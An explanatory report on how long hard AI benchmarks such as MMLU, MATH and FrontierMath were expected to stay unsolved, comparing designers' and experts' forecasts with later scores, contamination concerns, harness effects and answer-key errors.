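# How long designers expected hard AI benchmarks to last, and how long they lasted

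## Benchmarks, saturation and how a horizon is scored

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Its designers publish the scores of the best models at the time. Developers then test new models on the same tasks, and the rising scores serve as a rough public measure of progress. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups built benchmarks in mathematics, science, software and visual puzzles that they meant to stay hard for a long time. Some designers gave a rough estimate of how long, while others quoted experts' estimates or set up prizes on the assumption that the contest would be long. Readers can now check those expectations against the scores published since.

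*Dynatask* (2022), a paper on software for building benchmarks, describes the usual cycle, in which a research community adopts a dataset, tests models against it, and creates another once models do very well. The cycle has become much shorter. *Dynabench* (2021), by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, reports that models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but by 2021 routinely did so within a few years.

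### Headroom and saturation

Designers like a test on which current models score close to zero, because it leaves the most room to measure later models. That room is usually called headroom. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research institute Epoch AI, recalls in the institute's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that it was once "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero", and says designers now have to be cleverer about it.

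However, if every model starts between 2% and 4%, the test is about as useless for ranking them as one on which they all score 95%. Scores near the middle of the range are the most informative. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that fits S-shaped curves to published scores, illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. In this model, a score of 50% on one very hard mathematics test determines a system's place on a general index of capability to within about 0.75 points, compared with about 4 points for a score of 95%.

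For the same reason, some analysts convert scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the natural logarithm of a score divided by its shortfall from 100%. On that scale, the step from 5% to 50% is the same size as the step from 50% to 95%, and S-shaped progress appears as a straight line.

Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language benchmarks, split this into two conditions: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and they are approaching the highest score that the test seems to allow. Where only the first condition holds they speak of stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

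$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

R is the gap between the two models' scores divided by the noise expected in that gap. Using the square root of n instead of n keeps very large tests from dominating the comparison. S runs from 0 to 1. On a 400-question test where the leader scores 90% and the fifth model 50%, S is below 0.001 and the test separates them easily. With scores of 92% and 88%, S is about 0.84, which the study classes as high saturation. But with scores of 4% and 2%, S is about 0.87. S measures how closely scores are bunched, whether they are near zero or near the maximum, so the second condition is needed, especially for tests designed to start near zero.

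### Four tests from before 2023

GLUE, a set of nine tasks in understanding English, appeared in April 2018. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) reported a best average score of 70.0 and judged, correctly at the time, that solving the test was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". By early July 2019 the top score was 88.4, compared with 87.1 for non-expert humans.

Those figures come from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a versioned successor to GLUE, meaning a new and usually harder edition of a test by the same designers. The designers kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, tested both people and a strong language model on the candidates for the remaining places, and dropped those that were too easy for the model. They expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in several core areas of machine learning. About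 a year later, models had essentially reached the human level on SuperGLUE too.

In September 2020, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) aimed for breadth instead in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Their test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the best model they tested scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8% and thought the test "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost". GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and errors in about 6.5% of the questions leave little room for legitimate improvement. Whether MMLU proved enduring is partly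 a matter of judgment, since it lasted two and a half years if one counts to GPT-4's result and more than three if one counts to when the top scores converged.

MATH, from March 2021, looked likely to last much longer. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and their best model solved 6.9% of the test problems. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that they estimated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They wrote that if trends continued, simply using bigger versions of the same models "will not solve our task in the foreseeable future".

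On 30 June 2022, fifteen months after the release of MATH, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. Google had trained it further on some 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, rather than only making it bigger. The MATH team had said that progress would need new methods, so their conditional claim survives, but it gave little indication of when that progress would come. By the end of 2024 the record was 94.8%, the figure the forecasting site Metaculus used to settle Barnett's 2021 question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Skuse recounts in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that OpenAI's o1 reached that score.

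### Conditions that move a score

o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model. The term means a language model that its developers have trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits such systems with much of the recent gain in mathematics, coding and science. In 2021 the idea did not yet work on MATH. When Hendrycks and colleagues had their models write out a solution before giving the answer, accuracy went down.

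Long chains of thought use inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than the computation used to train it. The same model can therefore have several scores on one test, depending on how long it is allowed to think and how many attempts it gets. A record set at great expense still counts, but its date is different from the date when an ordinary user could get the same result.

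The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. It matters little on simple question-and-answer tests, but when the model acts step by step, it can matter more than the choice between two good models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Engineers at Anthropic ran another agent test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the same model, harness and tasks, and found that success rates rose when the running programs had more computing resources.

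An early dispute over a harness concerned MATH, where the official record in June 2023 was 69.6%. Within weeks a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and a reader asked why that did not count. Someone who had helped to collect the human scores replied that the human test-takers had worked without calculators, and that a contestant with a calculator can often try a thousand options by brute force.

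Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident. Students gathered the MMLU questions from free online sources, and many MATH problems are on a public website, so any developer who trains on a large part of the internet may include them unintentionally. The common defence is a held-out set of test items, which the designers keep from developers. GLUE already had a form of this in 2018. The answers to several of its test sets were private, and researchers uploaded their models' outputs to a server for marking. A semi-private set gives weaker protection. The designers do not publish it, but they submit it to models through an interface, so the company that operates the model could in principle log the questions.

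### Forecasts, remarks and implied horizons

A test's saturation horizon is the time its designer expected to pass before the test was saturated, whether stated or only implied. The evidence for a horizon can be of three kinds, which do not deserve equal weight: a designer's dated forecast, a remark by an outside expert whom the designers quoted, or an inference from the test's prize rules and design.

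A forecast that gives a date and numerical probabilities can be scored without arguing about what the forecaster meant. In July 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both MMLU and MATH, published probability distributions for the best scores on the two tests as of 30 June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reviewed the outcomes in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. They fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, which is good forecasting, though on only two questions. In 2021 his group had paid professional forecasters to predict the same benchmarks, and they did badly. They expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, where the result was 50.3%, and 57.1% on MMLU, where it was 68%. Both outcomes lay in the far tail of their distributions. Steinhardt had been surprised at the time by how much progress they expected on MATH by 2025.

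An expert's remark is a looser kind of prediction, because it usually has no date and the speaker stakes nothing on it. The designers also choose which remarks to print, and they have an obvious reason to prefer those that call their test hard. One example is the mathematician Terence Tao's comment on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Another comes from Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), which recounts that at least one person told the group releasing MATH that the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt admits he worried about this too. Such remarks are decent evidence of what informed people found plausible at the time, but when one is wrong, the error is primarily the speaker's and only secondarily the designers'. Steinhardt came to trust experts' formal predictions more than their informal statements.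 He noted that the experts he had thought too cautious in 2022 were talking in hallways, while those who did well in 2023 had written down numbers for a small reward. He allowed that selection may explain part of the difference, since experts who bother to register a forecast may be the better ones.

Implied horizons are the weakest evidence. In 2021, Steinhardt's group set up a contest that offered money for predictions of scores as late as June 2025, which makes sense only if the organisers expected the scores to be still changing four years later. That was nearly right for MATH, where the record was 94.8% six months before the last date. But organisers also choose closing dates to suit budgets and prize thresholds to attract entrants, so a forecast inferred from the rules is partly the reader's own. Undated phrases such as "enduring goalpost" belong with the implied horizons, because they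 can't be proved wrong on any particular date.

### The scoring rule

Each test gets the same four entries: the release date, the top score at release, the date of the first large jump, and the date when a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) passed either 85% or the human baseline, whichever came first. A jump is large if a single result is far above the trend of earlier results, as Minerva's was, though there is no exact cutoff.

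The 85% threshold is a convention, but a perfect score would be a worse one. Some MMLU questions are faulty, so a model that hadn't seen the answer key would never score 100%.

Human baselines need more care because each is only the score of a particular group of people on the same tasks. MMLU has two. Unspecialised workers recruited online scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 had already beaten when the benchmark was released. The expert figure of 89.8% rests partly on what the paper calls an educated guess. For MATH, six university students tried 20 problems each and scored between 40% and 90%. This report uses the baseline that the designers set as the target.

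Models can pass either mark before a benchmark is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models can remain distinguishable after they reach human level, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) adds that on some tasks, such as making a program run faster, the human result is not an upper limit. The rule therefore dates the end of a test somewhat early, so a difference of a month or two from the expected horizon should hardly count as a miss.

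Every score should be listed with the name of whoever ran the test, the version and the harness. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%. Both could have run the test correctly with different prompts or settings, which evaluators often don't publish. The set of questions sometimes differs too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

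Applied to three of the older tests, the rule gives the following.

| Test | Released | Top score at release | First large jump | Passed 85% or the human baseline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 80.2 (Google's BERT, late 2018) | By early July 2019: 88.4, against 87.1 for humans | Organisers' server, some answers private |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% | 68% by June 2022 | March 2023: 86.4% (GPT-4) | Developer's run, five worked examples in the prompt |
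| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 50.3% on 30 June 2022 (Minerva) | During 2024: above 90%, with o1 at 94.8% | Developers' runs; code-running systems excluded |

On these figures, MATH had the lowest starting score and lasted the longest, even though its record score rose by more than 40 points within fifteen months of release.

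## FrontierMath Tiers 1–3: "several years" and the o3 score

By autumn 2024 the best models solved more than 90% of the problems in MATH, so a new test had to be far harder to measure further progress. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced such a test in *FrontierMath* on 8 November. Epoch AI had collected hundreds of original problems from across modern mathematics, with help from more than 60 mathematicians. The mathematicians included professors, question-writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO, the main world contest for school pupils) and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. A specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one problem.

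### Unpublished problems with checkable answers

Every problem had to be new and unpublished so that no model could have trained on it, and Epoch AI kept all but a few sample problems private. Each problem has one definite answer, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula written in SymPy (a Python library for algebra). A short program checks only the final answer, so the model doesn't have to prove anything.

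Automatic marking is fast and objective, but it gives credit for lucky guesses. The designers wanted problems to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who hadn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of getting the answer. Reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, reported for TIME that the answers are often 30-digit numbers, which have too many possibilities to try one by one.

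Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, told Pillay that about a quarter of the problems were at IMO level, so an extremely gifted pupil could in theory solve them. Half needed a graduate education in mathematics. The remaining quarter came from the frontier of research and could be solved only by the top experts on each topic, who might need several days. These levels correspond to Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

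Epoch AI has since changed the labels. In its later description of the test, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tier 3 goes up to exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student, and only Tier 4, which was added later, counts as research-level mathematics. In November 2024, "research-level problems" meant the hardest problems in the original set.

The problems went through peer review, and a second review of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. A few weeks later, Besiroglu told Pillay that around 10% of the answers in the whole set were probably wrong. Both estimates were much too low. When Epoch AI corrected the enlarged benchmark in June 2026, it found errors in 42% of the problems.

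For the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early version of o1), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had plenty of time to think, and could write and run Python code to test ideas and revise their approach. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

The harness still works much the same way. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model may use up to a million tokens on a problem, must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000, and can run each program for at most 30 seconds. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

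### What one of the problems asks

Epoch AI published five sample problems with solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The easiest, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, concerns the equation

$$x^3y + y^3z + z^3x = 0.$$

The solver has to count its nonzero solutions over the field with 5¹⁸ elements, treating solutions that differ only by a common factor as one. This field is a finite number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. It has about 3.8 trillion elements, so checking every candidate solution would take more than 10²⁵ steps.

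A short program can count the solutions over small fields. It finds 6 over the field with 5 elements, 26 over the field with 25, and 126 over the field with 125. Continuing this pattern gives 5¹⁸ + 1, which is the wrong answer.

The right method uses a theorem from the Weil conjectures, a famous set of results about counting solutions in finite fields. The equation describes a smooth curve of genus 3 (roughly, a surface with three holes when one draws it over the complex numbers). For such a curve, the number of solutions over the field with 5ⁿ elements is

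$$N_n = 5^n + 1 - (\alpha_1^n + \alpha_2^n + \dots + \alpha_6^n),$$

where the α's are six complex numbers of absolute value √5 that come in conjugate pairs. The three small counts are exactly 5ⁿ + 1, so the sum of the α's is zero, and so are the sums of their squares and of their cubes. Given the pairing, those three facts determine all six numbers: they are the solutions of α⁶ = −125. Raising each to the 18th power gives (−125)³ = −5⁹, and therefore

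$$N_{18} = 5^{18} + 1 + 6 \cdot 5^9 = 3{,}814{,}708{,}984{,}376.$$

The solver has to know a deep theorem, but the rest takes only a few lines of code and some algebra. The grading program checks only the final integer, so a model would get full credit for the right integer even if it never verified that the curve is smooth or that the six numbers are the only possible ones.

In the hardest of the five samples, the solver must find, to seven decimal places, the share of primes p for which 2 has a larger order than 3 modulo p. The order of a number modulo p is the smallest positive exponent that gives a power of the number with remainder 1 on division by p. The problem includes a technical adjustment to avoid relying on an unproved hypothesis. Nobody had computed this share in the literature. Epoch AI's solution uses four stages of formulas and error estimates, then a C++ program to compute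 the digits.

### What people expected

In the launch announcement, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote only that they expected the benchmark "to become increasingly valuable as AI systems advance". This suggests they thought it would stay useful for some time, but it is too vague to score as a forecast.

The best-known expectation came from the Fields medallist Terence Tao, who had looked at some of the research-level problems. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes him as saying that the hardest problems "will resist AIs for several years at least". The news site AI World also ties the remark to Tier 3. In comments Epoch AI published at launch, Tao said that without a real expert in the area, basically the only way to solve these problems in the near term would be to use a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with a modern AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers,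 another Fields medallist, made no prediction. He said the questions he saw were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

In interviews that Epoch AI held with four mathematicians before o3 appeared, Tao also thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years, though he said a "Manhattan project" might achieve this within a decade. Richard Borcherds, also a Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in "about ten years or so", but stressed his uncertainty.

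Besiroglu's median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was 25%, with an 80% interval from 14% to 60%. This is compatible with Tao's remark, because a model could reach 25% by solving only the easiest quarter of the problems. Besiroglu also told Pillay that any system able to solve the whole benchmark would get close, within a couple of years, to automating many other fields of science and engineering.

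### 25.2% after 42 days

On 20 December 2024, 42 days after FrontierMath was released, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and reported that it scored 25.2% on the benchmark. That score reached Besiroglu's median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the livestream that the company got over 25% "with o3 in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reprinted. This means that OpenAI let the model use an unusually large amount of inference compute on each problem.

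Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the result "far better than our team expected so soon after release". He added that AI had hit a wall and smashed through it, referring to that autumn's debate over whether progress had stalled. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told The Obsolete Newsletter that he had expected this performance to take more than a year. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician and the test's main developer, was also shocked, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO". Besiroglu revised his forecast for the whole benchmark and now thought a score above 80% would take no more than "a year or two".

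None of this directly refuted Tao. His remark was about the research-level problems, while the 25.2% covered all tiers. Since about a quarter of the problems were IMO-level, o3 could in principle have reached that score without solving any problem of the kind Tao had reviewed. That probably isn't quite what happened, but the published score isn't enough to rule it out.

Better evidence on Tier 3 came in early 2025 from o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. OpenAI reported that, with high reasoning effort and access to Python, o3-mini solved more than 32% of all FrontierMath problems on the first attempt and more than 28% of those in Tier 3. If those figures are right, a good share of the problems Tao's remark covered went unsolved by AI for only about three months. But Epoch AI's own tests were evidence against this, because at medium effort o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2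 and 3.

### Who paid for the test, and who had the answers

Many people also learned through the o3 announcement that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Epoch AI acknowledged the support that same day in a footnote in the fifth update to its paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. Fortune (2025) soon wrote of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

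Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had both the questions and the solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch but received only shortly before o3. However, the agreement had allowed Epoch AI to tell its contributors that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

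OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. It could keep that promise and still use the problems to decide which training methods work, and one of the contributing mathematicians thought it likely that OpenAI was doing this at least indirectly. No developer has the solutions to the 50 held-out problems, so that set addresses the more serious worry that a model has learned the answers.

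Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but he said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model independently on the held-out set. In March 2025 the same contributor noted that no results for the set seemed to be public, and Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a separate held-out score for o3 since.

### The lower scores

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's models on the rest of the benchmark and got much lower scores than OpenAI had. It found 11% for o3-mini at high effort, where OpenAI had found 32%. Epoch AI said it didn't fully know OpenAI's methods, but suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more inference compute, or that the two might have run different sets of problems.

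OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The released model solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the model for cost, speed and everyday usefulness since the December demonstration, so it could differ from the version shown then. Epoch AI had also used an updated set of problems.

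A comment by Glazer explains much of the gap. He pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini had each given two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's results were close to the lower scores. Glazer didn't know exactly what produced the higher ones. It could have been extreme compute, tools, a better harness, a majority vote among many answers, or some mixture of these. He was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

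The 25.2% score was probably a real result from a system that no customer could use. Under the scoring rule, it still counts as the first large jump. Ordinary users didn't get a similar jump until some time after April 2025, when the small reasoning model o4-mini scored around 20%, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

### Do numerical answers measure mathematical ability?

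Even an undisputed score does not establish how good a model is at mathematics. David Matolcsi (2025) argued in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that FrontierMath was a poor guide to this. Matolcsi won a silver medal at the IMO as a student and works at the European AI Office, though he was writing in a personal capacity. He had been alarmed by o3's 25% score in December. He then tried o3-mini, which by OpenAI's figures scored at least as high as o3 when it could use Python.

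As far as he knew, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem. He also gave it problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian monthly contest for high-school students. It solved around 40% of the second-hardest kind and very few of the hardest. He judged this performance to be about the level of the best eighth-grader in Hungary. One problem asked whether a grasshopper could land on every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. The model got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time he tried. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved the problem in the contest.

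Matolcsi's main explanation was that FrontierMath, to make marking easy, uses only problems whose answer is a number or a similar object. He had helped choose problems for contests with this format and had found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. He thought the main idea of a problem in AIME, an American contest with integer answers, was almost always obvious to anyone who had seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty was calculating correctly in the time allowed. Proofs usually need more complex ideas. He knew that FrontierMath's creators had worked hard to avoid this weakness, but suspected that many of their problems had it anyway.

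He found support in OpenAI's own breakdown, which reported that o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3 problems and 32% of all problems. Its score therefore hardly depended on whether a problem was meant for a gifted pupil or a researcher. He guessed that a similar share of problems in each tier had turned out to be simple for the AI and required no real idea. If so, a later model's 60% would be very hard to interpret, because it might mean that AI had reached the level of a researcher, or only that it had become slightly better at the same unexpectedly simple problems.

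Glazer replied that Matolcsi had not tried the system that earned the high score. Matolcsi had used the ordinary chat interface, while OpenAI's run of o3-mini used far more reasoning time. Glazer had the written reasoning from that run. It was extremely long, and the model often disputed its own steps, corrected errors and backtracked until it reached a solution it was confident in. That is closer to real mathematical work than Matolcsi had assumed. But Glazer conceded that the performance people could get from o3-mini was certainly not enough to crush the IMO, and he said he would update his IMO predictions with what he learned from the reasoning.

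Matolcsi accepted this as an interesting update and added a note to his essay. He had not expected extra time to help a model tell good arguments from bad ones. His broader point was still that he would rather see results on the IMO than on a test he could not read.

Glazer partly agreed with him about secrecy. Keeping the problems private prevents contamination, but then hardly anyone outside can judge what a score is worth. Glazer wondered whether a future project could collect 30 new problems a month, test every model on them at once and then publish them.

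Publishing the problems would not guarantee that people checked them closely. Matolcsi had noticed that the hardest public sample, the one about orders of 2 and 3, made no sense as stated, because its author had written the wrong definition. It had been on the website for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the mistake. The author agreed that the formula was wrong and corrected it, but objected to calling the problem nonsense, since models seemed to have interpreted it as he intended.

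A contributor to the project also supported Matolcsi, saying that the problems varied greatly in how easy their answers were to guess. He had treated guessproofness as a critical requirement in his own problems, but another mathematician, Daniel Litt, had written that he hadn't fully absorbed that requirement.

Later tests suggest that the gap Matolcsi described in the models of early 2025 did not last, and that by October 2026 the best systems could do both kinds of mathematics. That month, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems that required written solutions. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty expert reviewers graded the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, and a harness built on the same model answered nine.

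### The scores up to late 2026

By December 2025, the best score on Tiers 1–3 was 40.7%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort. In spring 2026, Skuse gave the record as 50%, from GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% in Epoch AI's standard harness, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

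| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | Epoch AI's run |
| 20 December 2024 | o3, version before release | 25.2% | OpenAI's run, very high inference compute |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini, high effort | 32% and 11% | OpenAI's run with Python; Epoch AI's run |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | About 10% | Epoch AI's run |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | About 20% | Epoch AI's run |
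| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 40.7% | Problems before correction |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Problems before correction |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Epoch AI's run, corrected problems |

Some of the rise from 50% to 87% came from the June 2026 correction, which removed errors that had lowered earlier scores. Without those errors, a model might have passed 85% sooner. The June result weakens the suspicion that OpenAI's access explains the progress, since Anthropic had no such access.

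FrontierMath's designers set no human target at launch, so only the 85% mark applies. A model passed it about nineteen months after release.

Besiroglu's first forecast did well. The score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, was above his median of 25% but within his interval of 14% to 60%, although a correct answer key would have moved the score nearer the top of that interval. His forecast was only moderately cautious for the date he had named, though it looked a year too slow when judged by o3 alone. His second forecast, that scores would exceed 80% within "a year or two" of o3, came true after eighteen months.

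Sevilla and Glazer left no dated forecast of the score, so their surprise shows only that they expected 25% to take longer. Glazer's prediction about the IMO can be checked against the model OpenAI released, and by his later account it was wrong.

Tao's prediction was the least accurate. "Several years at least" is vague, but it can hardly mean less than three years, which would run to November 2027. Claude Fable 5 missed 13% of the problems in June 2026. If Tier 3 still made up about a quarter of the set, the model solved nearly half of that tier even if every miss fell in it. The true share was probably much higher, because the same model scored 88% on Tier 4, which is harder than anything Tao had reviewed. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on Tier 4 by September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These models worked without the graduate student Tao had thought necessary in the near term. He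 was right that the hardest problems would outlast the o3 announcement, but they lasted less than two years.

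## FrontierMath Tier 4, the corrected version and Open Problems

In December 2024, the month o3 scored 25.2%, Epoch AI announced a fourth, harder tier of FrontierMath. It wanted problems so difficult that an AI system able to solve them would show ability comparable to that of an entire top mathematics department. The announcement gave no date, but the comparison suggests that Epoch AI expected the tier to last a long time. Epoch AI disclosed soon afterwards that OpenAI had paid for this tier too.

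### Writing problems against a working model

The project ended with a two-day symposium in Berkeley, California, in spring 2025. Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. Participants then worked with colleagues in nearby fields to make the problems harder for current AI systems. Judges gave a prize for the best problem, based partly on how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI.

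Scientific American reported that thirty mathematicians spent the weekend questioning a reasoning model, and that its answers stunned them. Ken Ono, of the University of Virginia, said colleagues had told him that such models were "approaching mathematical genius". So the authors had a clear warning before they finished the test. The starting score was low partly because they had revised their problems to defeat the models of early 2025. A later model without those weaknesses could immediately score much higher.

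Epoch AI completed the 50 Tier 4 problems on 30 June 2025, according to the version history at systems-analysis.ru. Two are public samples, leaving 48 for testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes them as research-level problems that can take experts weeks. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Models may search the web during the test, including for papers, because the problems are unpublished.

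The best model at launch, o4-mini, solved three problems, or 6.3%. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most leading models scored zero. Wolf also quotes Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, who thought that AI would solve some problems within five or ten years and might not solve others for fifty. If Pak meant the problems in the test, he was far too cautious, but he may have been talking about mathematics in general.

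People who forecast only a few months ahead did better. On launch day, a user of the play-money forecasting site Manifold opened the market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covered scores through the end of 2025. At one point, traders gave a 50% chance to a best score between 10% and 20%, and 28% to one between 20% and 30%. The record at the end of the year was 19%, but the market was very small.

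### From 3 problems to 40

| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 | Epoch AI's run |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | Epoch AI's run |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | Epoch AI's run, larger token budget |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | Epoch AI's run, by hand on the ChatGPT website |
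| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | Epoch AI's run, before the model's release |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | Epoch AI's run, corrected problems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | OpenAI's figure, corrected problems |

Each problem is worth about two percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little. GPT-5 Pro took the record in October 2025 by solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the institute raised the token limit per problem tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out.

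The 88% comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced the corrected test on 12 June. The Decoder gave about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same version, and noted that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. OpenAI itself reported 83% for its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Under the scoring rule, Tier 4 lasted about eleven months from launch to the 85% mark. Claude Fable 5 passed that mark on Tiers 1–3 at the same time, with a slightly lower score than on Tier 4. For that model, problems for researchers were about as hard as problems for graduate students.

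OpenAI's access to 28 of the Tier 4 problems doesn't seem to have inflated its scores. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 11 of the held-out problems and 7 of the others. On Tiers 1–3, however, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out problems, solving 42% of them and 52% of the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found neither of that model's two gaps statistically significant. Glazer had wanted this kind of check for o3, but it came more than a year later and for a different model.

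Several problem authors looked at how the models had solved their problems. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Ono was generally favourable about the solution to his problem but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Jay Pantone accepted the answers to his two problems but noted that both relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the work. The problem then tests something different from what its author had in mind, although a human researcher would be pleased to find such a preprint.

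### The audit

Epoch AI found the first errors in January 2026, while marking GPT-5.2 Pro's answers. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grading program, and five OpenAI models or settings had solved it without getting credit. Another had a faulty statement. Epoch AI also found a misprint in one of the public sample problems. Several models had been correctly answering the question as printed, but its author had intended a different answer.

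Epoch AI then used AI to review the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026, it reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores.

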